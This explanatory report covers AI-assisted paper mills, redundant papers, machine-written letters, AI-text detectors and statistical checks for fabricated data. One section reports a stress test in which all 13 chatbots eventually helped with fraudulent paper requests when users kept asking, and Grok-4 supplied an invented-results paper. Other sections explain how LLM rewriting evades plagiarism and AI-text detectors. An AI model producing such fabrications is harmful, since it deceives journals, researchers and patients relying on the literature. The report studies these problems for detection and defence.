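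If a result further down the ranking gets a smaller adjusted value, the earlier result takes that value too. One vitamin D paper had a *p*-value of 0.032, which tied for 22nd and 23rd place. With *m* = 28, the sum in brackets is about 3.93, so the adjusted value is 0.032 × 28 × 3.93 / 23, or about 0.15, well above the usual limit of 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 findings survived the correction.

Some authors also used only part of the data. NHANES had data on diabetes from 1999 to 2020, but two papers relating diabetes to the same measure of inflammation used different periods, 2003–2018 and 2017–2020. Neither choice is necessarily dishonest, but an author who tries several periods and reports the one with the best result is more likely to find a spurious link.

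The formulaic papers spread too early for ChatGPT to have started the trend. Their number had already jumped to 33 in 2022, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year. Free software for downloading and analysing NHANES data may have helped them spread. The main author's institution was in China for 292 of the 316 papers from 2021 to 2024, compared with two of the 25 before that. Suchak and colleagues suggest that career incentives, or small groups producing many papers each, could explain the change. Language models probably made the writing faster, but these counts don't measure by how much.

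The growth extends beyond NHANES. Spick and colleagues forecast how many papers would use each of 36 large health datasets if pre-2023 trends had continued, then compared the forecast with the actual numbers. Nine datasets stood out as likely targets, including NHANES and UK Biobank, according to GRADE Working Group's *AI-Assisted Paper Mills Are Flooding Health Research Databases* (2026). This method can detect a change after 2022 but can't identify its cause.

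### The same result, published again

Many of the NHANES papers repeat one another. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, searched for papers that tested the same factor against the same illness in the same national population, with at most minor differences in years, sex or age range. They found 411 such papers, published in 112 journals between January 2021 and July 2025. Six of them linked chronic kidney disease to the oxidative balance score, a measure of diet and lifestyle.

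The annual number of these redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Chance, rather than copying, could explain much of the increase, because authors who choose independently from the same list of factors and illnesses will sometimes choose the same combination. The number of such matches grows roughly with the square of the number of papers, since each paper could match any of the others. Suchak's count of formulaic papers rose nearly sixfold over the same period, which could multiply the matches by about 33. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different sets of papers.

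Authors often submitted matching papers at almost the same time, before they could have read one another's published versions. They might have had the same idea, or a paper mill might have sold several versions at once. Maupin and colleagues say that their findings don't establish how the duplicates came about.

The journals could have noticed many of these duplicates without knowing who or what wrote them. The same journal published a redundant pairing 67 times, including 29 times at *Frontiers in Nutrition*. In those cases, an editor could have found an earlier paper by searching the journal's own website.

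Repetition can also make a weak result look well supported. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that used real data and reported that low vitamin D is associated with depression. A more thorough analysis, also of real data, from NHANES, found that the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, and the thorough one had two.

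### Rewriting somebody else's paper

Maupin and colleagues also tested whether a language model could disguise a copied paper. They had three models rewrite published NHANES papers, and they changed the numbers to suit a slightly different group of patients. Nobody had analysed those patients, so the results were fabricated as well as copied. The work took about two hours per paper.

The researchers ran the three manuscripts through iThenticate, a program that many publishers use to find copied text. The overall similarity scores were 26%, 19% and 14%, and no single source accounted for more than 5%, the level above which they expected an editor to worry. The manuscripts contained no tortured phrases. The result makes sense because iThenticate compares wording, which the models had changed, but three papers are too few to estimate how often such copies would get through.

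Seongjin Hong, an associate editor at a scientific journal, has received similar papers from strangers. *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* (Hong, 2025) describes more than 20 submissions that copied the structure, methods and figures of published studies. Their similarity scores were about 2–5%, compared with 10–15% for genuine manuscripts, whose authors reuse standard phrases. An unusually low score might therefore help an editor spot a fake, but it wouldn't have caught Maupin's three test papers, whose scores were at or above the usual range.

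Most of Hong's submissions had a single author who listed a famous university as their affiliation but gave a private email address. Hong tried to trace the authors and found that none of them existed. One paper described a foreign researcher collecting environmental samples alone in a country where, according to a reviewer from there, this isn't allowed.

An invented author can't use a publication to get a job, so Hong was puzzled about the motive. Hong suspected, as Schuklenk had at *Bioethics*, that somebody was testing an AI program on journals, and wondered about a campaign to discredit particular fields. A mill could also have planned to replace the invented name with a customer's after acceptance. The evidence doesn't favour any of these explanations. Hong rejected the papers immediately, but admitted they were fairly easy to spot because each copied a single source. A paper assembled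 from dozens of sources would be much harder to recognise.

### Letters to the editor

A letter commenting on a published article is short and needs no data. The article supplies the topic, and journals don't usually send letters to referees. Many researchers still list letters among their publications.

Carlos Chaccour, a malaria specialist at the University of Navarra, became suspicious in 2025 when the *New England Journal of Medicine* forwarded a letter criticising one of his articles. The letter writer complained that he had ignored an important paper showing that mosquitoes become resistant to the drug ivermectin. Chaccour had written that paper himself, and it did not show this. The letter also misdescribed another of his papers, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Sneaks Into Scientific Publications*. The letter writer had published no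 letters in 2024 and 84 in 2025, on 58 topics.

In *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues examined more than 730,000 letters published since 2005. They looked for "prolific debutantes", newcomers who suddenly joined the top 5% of letter writers. From 2023 to 2025, these newcomers made up 3% of active letter writers but produced 22% of the letters, according to JournalMetrics. *Pandora's Box* reports that 1,930 journals printed their letters. The *Lancet* alone ran 175 of them, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* ran 122.

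Publication counts can't show who wrote a particular letter. It's hard to believe that one doctor wrote 84 letters on 58 topics in a year without a machine, but some of the other newcomers may have worked hard and written their own. The letter about ivermectin is better evidence, because its author had evidently not read the papers it cited. Chaccour could tell because he knew what was in those papers, even though a language model can easily write a plausible criticism with plausible references.

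### A real experiment without a scientist

The AI Scientist, the automated system that can produce a machine-learning paper for about $140, gets its results by running experiments. Given a general topic, it searches the literature, proposes an idea, and writes and runs code to test it. The measurements go into the model's context before it writes the results section, so the reported results can depend on the data, which is impossible when a chatbot has only a title.

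In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted one, which tested a way of training a small language-processing network so that its internal states would change smoothly over time, and discussed how hard this was to achieve. Smoother changes might help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts. Reviewers gave the paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025).

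Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, said the developers had the organisers' permission and had decided in advance to withdraw any accepted paper. The developers hadn't edited the papers. They acted more responsibly than the people behind most stings, because they didn't deceive the organisers and the paper never entered the literature.

A workshop is easier to get into than a main conference. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who described the system in *Nature*, call the workshop standard "substantially lower but still non-trivial". This workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If each of three papers had a 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), so one acceptance in three is no better than an average human author would expect. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed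 peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, thought a mediocre graduate student could have done as well.

Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, called the papers "okay but not great". The system ran on models such as GPT-4o, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so his verdict applies only to what was possible in 2025. Other groups also reported acceptances. The company Intology said its system, Zochi, had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of a leading conference on language processing, though people checked the results and corresponded with the reviewers.

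A climate-sceptic article published in 2025 openly credited xAI's language model Grok 3 as an author, so using the model to write it didn't make it a hoax. The article's claims about the climate still need checking against the evidence.

### Which requests chatbots refuse

Most of these products depend on a commercial model whose developer could train it to refuse fraudulent requests. Alexander Alemi, a researcher at Anthropic working in a personal capacity, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg tested how well 13 models do this. Ginsparg founded arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, and submissions to it have surged. They published their results in January 2026, and Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes them.

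The test used five classes of request, from naive to plainly malicious. At the naive end, an amateur who doubted Einstein asked where to post a theory of gravity. At the other end, a user wanted to damage a competitor by submitting bad papers under the competitor's name. Another request was for a machine-learning paper with invented results. Grok-4 resisted some requests at first, but in one case it supplied such a paper and labelled it fictional, a label the user could delete.

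The outcome depended heavily on whether the user kept asking. When the testers asked only once, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request. In longer conversations with simple follow-ups, such as asking for more detail, all 13 models eventually helped with at least some requests, either by doing what the user wanted or by giving information that would make it easier. The Claude models resisted repeated requests best, while the Grok models and early versions of GPT did worst.

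Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, the programming assistant that did most of the work of designing and running the test. A language model also judged the answers. The ranking could still be right, but a repeat by people with no connection to any of the companies would be more convincing. The definition of help was also broad, covering both finished fakes and advice that might be useful to a fraudster.

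Anthropic ran a similar test but counted only answers that contained material someone could use fraudulently. Claude Opus 4.6 produced such material about 1% of the time, compared with more than 30% for Grok-3. Grok-3 was about a year older, so part of the gap may reflect general progress in training models to refuse. Developers have since released newer models, which neither test covered.

Better refusals by chatbots would mainly make it harder to invent studies. They would do little about formulaic papers, because a request to analyse a public health survey is legitimate, and the chatbot cannot detect that five other people have already published the same result.

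## Telling machine-written text from human text

Labbé could detect SCIgen papers by their word counts because the papers all come from the same templates. Language models don't write from templates, so detectors have to look for other signs of machine writing. Many measure how predictable the wording is.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the text's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

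perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose the last sentence of a paper begins "These results suggest that". The table compares two possible endings, using made-up probabilities and counting each word as one token.

| Ending | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| further research is needed | 0.25, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| further mice would help | 0.25, 0.002, 0.1, 0.02 | 0.000001 | 31.6 |

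A perplexity of 2.2 means that each word was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 2.2 equally likely words.

Language models mostly choose probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. But people write predictable sentences too, such as the standard patient consent statements in medical papers. Machine text can also have high perplexity. Diago's paper on childbirth and the Fibonacci sequence probably does, because a detector doesn't have the prompt that made the paper's odd sentences likely.

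### How detectors work

Binoculars, a free detector released in 2024, tries to correct for unusual subjects by using two similar language models. It first calculates the text's perplexity under one of them. It then calculates the cross-perplexity, which is how surprising one model's predictions are to the other, averaged over the text. An unusual subject tends to raise both numbers, so Binoculars uses their ratio:

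score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity).

A passage that scores below a fixed threshold counts as machine-written. If the cross-perplexity is 18, a passage with a perplexity of 8 scores 0.72 and one with a perplexity of 20 scores 1.04.

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a classifier. Its developers trained a neural network on a large set of texts labelled as human or machine-written, adjusting its parameters until it could tell them apart. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference that has used Pangram, reports that the program splits a long paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains machine text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of flagged windows, so a paper can score 100% even if a machine didn't write every word.

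A watermark is a hidden pattern that the model's developer adds while the program is writing. In one common design, the program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a new division for each token. It then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of text without a watermark, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A count of 150 would be about seven standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion texts.

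Watermarks therefore allow far stronger conclusions than perplexity, but only if the developer has added one and lets journals check for it. The absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since it could have come from a different model. Watermarks also work poorly in stock phrases, because the model has few good words to choose from. After "written informed", for example, it will almost always choose "consent", whether or not the watermark favours that word.

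### Accuracy on scientific papers

Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of machine texts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. The four people who tried to pick out ChatGPT's medical abstracts in 2023 had a sensitivity of 68% and a false-positive rate of 14%. Changing the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human text, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector.

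The first results on scientific text varied widely. In 2023 Heather Desaire and colleagues trained a small classifier on introductions from chemistry journals and reported almost perfect accuracy in detecting ChatGPT's imitations. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) found that three general online detectors had modest to poor accuracy on abstracts and did worst when ChatGPT had only polished a person's text. Desaire's detector had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of text it was tested on.

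More recent commercial detectors do much better. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The researchers also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve the prose, and write a new one from the full article.

| Abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
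|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the 2013–2015 abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Rewritten from the 2023–2025 abstract | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Newly written from the 2013–2015 article | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| Newly written from the 2023–2025 article | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Pangram distinguished the older abstracts from their rewrites with an AUROC of 0.98, but it missed more than a third of the rewrites at the threshold Karr and colleagues used. An editor can't determine from an AUROC how many papers a detector will miss or wrongly flag at the journal's threshold.

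Karr and colleagues describe Pangram's flags on abstracts rewritten by a model as a false-positive risk, because an honest author might use a model to improve the English. But they had told the model to make at least some changes and hadn't limited it to grammar, so Pangram was right that a model had altered the wording. The flags would harm authors only if someone treated them as proof of misconduct.

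The detector Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of those in chemistry, most likely because theologians had used language models more than chemists. Karr and colleagues warn that detectors may react to the long, academic words common outside the sciences. If theologians' ordinary style set off Pangram, it should have flagged some of the 74 older theology abstracts, but it flagged none.

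Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that detectors often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for machine text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, followed this up by testing 13 free detectors on a large collection of manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. They assumed that the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 were human-written. On these, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for Log-rank. The four simplest detectors, which measure predictability directly, each flagged at least 99.8%.

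A detector that flags almost everything is useless, but not necessarily biased against non-native speakers. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, but they did compare each manuscript with the version a native-speaking editor had corrected. Editing raised the false-positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Authors therefore can't count on professional editing to prevent a false accusation.

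A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as "flagged". GPTZero and Pangram can each label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both rarely gave the "AI" label to university application essays from before ChatGPT. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident labels, its false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

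*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit of four detectors, describes a method in which an institution decides how much human writing it is willing to flag wrongly, for instance 0.5%, and then compares the detectors at that rate. Pangram did best by this standard, according to the business school Chicago Booth, though the researchers advised repeating the audit regularly because both the detectors and the language models change.

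### When a new model comes out

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how much such changes matter. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each of 4,000 abstracts to its key points and write it out again. The abstracts were published between 2009 and 2018 in *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. Binoculars and three other free detectors missed more than two thirds of every model's rewrites, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts. Binoculars' perfect record on the editing company's manuscripts is therefore less impressive, because a detector can avoid false positives by flagging very little.

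Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, again allowing 1% false positives. A detector trained on one model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. Detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company caught more than 85% in 18 of 20 cases, but in the other two they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Detectors trained on new models could also fail on older ones, as when those trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

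The detectors seem to have relied on vocabulary. The more two models' word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one model's text did on the other's, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their closest predecessors'.

A journal could run a separate detector for every model, but the false positives add up. Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors together caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

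Pangram made the same trade-off more sharply. It flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram retired that version on 30 September 2026, and its successor may do better. A Pangram flag is good evidence that a model reworded the text, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that no model was used. All the rewrites in this experiment were based on abstracts of published studies, so even a correct flag did not indicate that a study was fabricated.

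### Estimates for a whole literature

Word counts can be more reliable for measuring machine-written text across a million papers than for identifying it in one. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues developed a method based on "excess vocabulary", words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. In 2025 they estimated that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the method and applied it to nearly 1.2 million full papers.

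The method starts with a marker word, such as "these" or "delves". Let q be the share of papers that contain it and β the share of papers written with some help from a model. Let p_human be the share that would contain the word if nobody used models, and p_LLM the share that contain it among papers written with a model's help. Then

q = (1 − β) p_human + β p_LLM,

and so

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human).

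Nobody can observe p_LLM directly, but it can't be more than 1. Putting 1 in its place gives the lowest possible value of β:

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human).

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with the 33% predicted from the 2018 to 2022 trend. If that prediction was right, at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of the abstracts involved a model. Holzwarth and colleagues got higher estimates by counting papers that contained any of a set of marker words. By this measure, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of a model's help that month.

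The same numbers can't be used to identify individual machine-written papers. Of every 100 abstracts from that month, about 50 contained "these", and about 33 would have contained it without language models. The extra 17 are good evidence that models had changed the literature, but there is no way to tell from the word which of the 50 they are. An author who has always liked the word "pivotal" raises its frequency both before and after 2022, so the subtraction removes this effect from the estimate. But if the word were used to judge that author's paper, the habit would count as evidence of machine writing.

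Detectors can also help estimate how common machine text is across many papers, even if they are unreliable on individual ones. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*. The share flagged as containing more than 10% machine text rose from 0% in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. Before AI writing tools were popular, the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of articles in a month, probably by mistake. Subtracting that share still leaves about nine percentage points, so the increase was real even if some of the individual flags were wrong. Only six of the 195 flagged articles disclosed that a model had helped with the writing.

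The estimate of 89% is much higher partly because it is for a later date and counts papers in which a model only lightly edited a single passage. In passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of a model about twice as often in discussion sections (68%) as in methods sections (32%). For 2025 as a whole, their estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from the rest of the world. Many authors in the second group presumably used a model to improve their English.

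Other fields show a similar rise. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that Holzwarth and colleagues' method gives 41.9% for Korean journal abstracts in 2025 and 72.1% in 2026. Choosing the set of words slightly differently raises the second figure to 81.1%, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

The main weakness is the prediction of what people would have written without language models. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) points out that nobody has been able to observe this since November 2022. People may pick up words that models use often or start avoiding them, and the models change too. "Delve" was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). An editor who still searches for it will miss most recent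 machine text. Holzwarth and colleagues are somewhat reassured by surveys, including one in mid-2025 in which more than 70% of researchers said they used a model for help with writing.

### Judging the whole paper

Binoculars and Pangram examine wording, so they can't notice that a paper never discusses one of its own tables. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, looked for faults of this kind. Their test set, SciSlopBench, contains 390 AI-generated papers, mostly in computer science, each paired with a human paper on a similar topic. They scored every paper on six faults:

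- sections, figures and tables that no other section refers to
- sentences that mostly repeat an earlier section
- claims in the introduction that come before their supporting context
- citations that the author doesn't relate to any other work
- diagrams of the method cluttered with results or experimental settings
- tables of results without a single concrete example anywhere in the paper

The combined score correctly identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars and 50% for guessing. Using the first fault alone raised accuracy to 90.5%.

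Editors don't receive papers in matched pairs, though. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the human papers, the combined score caught only 27% of the AI papers, hardly more than Binoculars' 24%. The first fault alone caught 65%, which makes it the most promising of the six for screening, but it would need a new test on papers from other sources.

The comparison was also uneven. The human papers had all been good enough for a leading journal or conference, whereas 247 of the AI papers were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-written research that rejected 199 of them. The score may therefore partly measure quality. It also distinguished rejected from accepted papers at the ICLR conference in every year from 2017 to 2025, including the years before ChatGPT was released. Oh and colleagues also read the human papers from their source files but had to reconstruct 229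 of the AI papers from PDFs, which could have lost some references between sections.

The other 143 AI papers came from FARS, a system that runs experiments and writes them up. These papers are badly organised, but they report real experiments, and a detector would have to flag all of them to get a perfect score on SciSlopBench.

### From a flag to a fabricated study

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions, of which 200 are both fabricated and machine-written. The other 9,800 report real studies, but a model drafted 30% of these papers. The journal uses a detector that flags 95% of machine-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

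| Submissions | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, machine-written | 200 | 190 |
| Honest, machine-drafted | 2,940 | 2,793 |
| Honest, human-written | 6,860 | 69 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,052 |

Of the 3,052 papers the detector flags, 98% are machine-written, but only 190, about 6%, are fabricated. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would turn away 2,862 honest ones, nearly all of them flagged because their authors had used a language model to write up real work.

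Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag 3,140 papers, of which only 200, about 6%, would be fabricated. The rest would be honest papers drafted with models. The fabricated share depends mainly on how many honest authors use models, and that number is growing. If models drafted 60% of the honest papers, the share would fall to about 3%.

In this example, a flagged paper is more likely to be fabricated than the average submission, since only 2% of all submissions were. An editor might reasonably use flags to decide which papers to check first, but would then have to examine the data and references. Some fabricated papers may also go unflagged, because forgers who write their own text leave no machine wording to detect.

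### What a flag can justify

A detector's flag is more useful when a journal or conference has a rule about the writing itself. In 2026 NeurIPS required papers in its position-paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, to be substantially human-written. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor edits. The track's chairs ran the detector Pangram on 969 submissions, and 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. As a check, they ran it on 159 papers from a similar conference held in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none reached 50%.

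The chairs worried that a few machine-written sentences could cause a whole 300-word window to be flagged, so they repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also took passages from ten older papers and had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite them in various ways. Pangram flagged the uses that the policy clearly banned and none of the edits that the policy allowed. Ten passages are too few to be conclusive, because even a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of permitted edits would have about a 6% chance of flagging none out of ten. However, NeurIPS normally acted only when Pangram had flagged at least 80% of a paper's windows, so a few isolated errors would not have led to action.

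The chairs combined the scores with other evidence to reach their decisions.

| Score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None required | Rejected without review | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author with several solo submissions, or with another rejected paper | Rejected without review | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejected without review | 22 |
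| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The 123 groups of authors had until 15 June to show, from their document's version history, that they had developed the paper's substance before using AI. This was a fair request, because an honest author who keeps drafts can meet it. The decision to give the other 178 no ordinary right of appeal is harder to defend. Some of the 79 may have had the same scores as papers whose authors got a chance to respond, and differed only in what else one of their authors had submitted.

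Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, propose that journals and conferences test for breaches of their stated rules rather than for machine text. They compare two peer reviewers. One writes a review and asks a model to correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other breaks the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, but then writes every word of the review alone. A text detector would flag the first reviewer and miss the second. A watermark has the same limitation, because it is evidence of a breach only where the rules forbid machine drafting.

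Under their proposal, a conference would decide, before looking at any submissions, how many false accusations it can tolerate. It would then measure how often the detector flags permitted and forbidden uses, consider other evidence such as drafts and disclosures, and let the accused reply. NeurIPS did some of this, but its chairs chose the window size after scoring the submissions, and their post doesn't give an acceptable rate of false accusations.

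Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also show why that rate matters even when machine writing is itself the offence. In their example, a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate checks 20,000 submissions. If 5% of authors have broken the rule, it flags 800 of them and 190 innocent authors. If only 1% have, it flags 160 of them and 198 innocent authors, although its AUROC is unchanged. Wrongful flags were probably a smaller share of the total at NeurIPS, where violations seem to have been common. With a 1% false-positive rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about ten of the 969 submissions, and the chairs acted on 301.

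Editors don't always act on suspicions of machine writing. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes reviewing substantially AI-generated manuscripts for three reputable journals. In each case the authors had disclosed too little or nothing, and the editors declined to act when Munger told them. Munger was sure of recognising the style, but an editor can't easily check that judgement. Rejecting such papers for being bad, as the title recommends, avoids the need to prove who wrote them, but it would not stop a fabricated paper that is well written.

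## Fabricated data, tables and images

A well-written fabricated paper may still contain numbers that no study could have produced. Real measurements constrain one another because they come from the same people and events. A patient's age has to agree with their date of birth and the date of the visit. A clinic that closes at weekends records no visits on Sundays. People who see badly before an eye operation tend to see worse than other patients after it. Anyone who invents a dataset has to reproduce all of these connections and may overlook some of them.

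In November 2023 the Italian eye specialist Andrea Taloni and two colleagues reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to fabricate clinical trial data. They paired the model with a tool for running Python programs, according to AIScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), a reprint of a *Nature* news story. The data compared two kinds of corneal transplant and wrongly made one look better. A real trial of 77 people in 2010 had found similar results for both up to two years after surgery, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. Taloni's co-author Giuseppe Giannaccare said they wanted to show that a model could produce such data in minutes, even if the data contradicted real evidence.

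*Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the file. According to passages of *Nature*'s story quoted on Campfyre, they found that many participants had a first name that didn't match their recorded sex. For both vision and an eye-imaging test, measurements from before the operation didn't correlate with those from after it. Wilkinson and Lu also looked for odd patterns of digits and found that too many of the ages ended in 7 or 8.

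The missing correlation is the most damaging of these faults. Typing errors can explain a wrongly recorded sex, but they wouldn't remove the link between an eye's condition before and after surgery. However, Wilkinson and Lu knew that the data were false and had the whole file, so their success doesn't show that a referee with only the finished article would have noticed anything.

### Averages that no set of answers can produce

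Readers usually see averages rather than individual measurements, but even an average can be impossible. Suppose 25 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The 25 answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48, so no set of answers can produce 3.47.

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, turned this arithmetic into a general check. (GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".) If N people gave whole-number answers and the paper prints the mean M to two decimal places, there must be a whole number T, the total, such that

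(M − 0.005) × N ≤ T < (M + 0.005) × N.

In the example T would have to lie between 86.625 and 86.875, and no whole number does.

The test works best on small groups. With 25 answers, a mean can end in only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit decimals, so a mean typed at random would fail 75% of the time. With 75 answers it would fail only 25% of the time, although six random means would have only an 18% chance of all passing. With 100 or more answers, practically every mean passes. A pass shows only that the mean is possible, not that anybody collected the answers.

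A mean can fail the GRIM test and still be correct. A mean of 3.47 is impossible for 25 people who each gave one whole-number answer, but it is possible if each person's score is the average of three answers (260/75) or if only 19 of the 25 answered the question (66/19). *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute of this kind over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic assumed that each man had given one rating and calculated that several of the means were impossible. The experimenters replied that they had averaged two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible.

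The same commentary describes a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group. Each person's score on one self-esteem measure was the sum of eight yes-or-no items, so it had to be a whole number, but the paper reported means of 5.67 and 5.77. Neither is possible with normal rounding, but totals of 227 and 231 would give these means if somebody had cut off the third decimal instead of rounding it. The journal later retracted the article after readers raised concerns about its data and *p*-values, but the retraction would be hard to justify from these two means alone.

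Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 articles from three leading psychology journals. Only 71 had small enough groups and the right kind of data, and 36 of those contained at least one mean that looked impossible. They asked for the data behind the 21 most serious cases and got usable answers for nine. All nine articles contained reporting errors, mostly ordinary ones. Several authors had given the wrong sample size or forgotten about missing answers. One had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, so the first group's mean was counted as a participant in the second group. Brown and Heathers had also made a mistake, by overlooking that one score combined several questions.

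These nine cases show that honest authors often publish impossible means. They can't be used to estimate how many of the 36 articles were fraudulent, because a forger would have been less likely to send the data. Four authors refused after a second request, two of them in identical words.

### Baseline tables in clinical trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment. The paper normally includes a baseline table, which gives each group's average age, weight and so on before treatment. Chance should make the groups differ slightly. According to *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, forgers tend to make them too alike, because similar groups look good to referees. Some forgers instead make them too different, probably because they don't know how much random groups vary.

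John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Torquay, England, developed a way to measure this. For each variable, the method uses the printed means, standard deviations and group sizes to calculate a *p*-value, here the probability that chance would make the groups differ by at least as much as they do. It converts each *p*-value into a score z on the normal curve and combines the k scores:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k.

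It then converts Z back into a single *p*-value for the trial. If the trials are sound and the method's assumptions hold, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 10% of trials should have a value below 0.05 or above 0.95.

Suppose a trial reports five variables, each with a *p*-value of 0.95. The groups would be that similar on any one variable in about one in 20 trials, which is not suspicious by itself. Each *p*-value corresponds to a z of 1.645, so the combined Z is 1.645 × √5, or 3.68. Groups should be that similar overall in only about one in 8,500 trials. This assumes the five variables are independent. If they were five measures of body size that rise and fall together, they would amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and the true figure would be closer to one in 20.

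In 2012 Carlisle used an early version of his method on trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. The investigation that followed led to 172 retractions. Carlisle then examined 5,087 trials from eight journals in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). Combined p-values fell within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in 15.2% of the unretracted trials and 43% of the 72 retracted ones, compared with the expected 10%.

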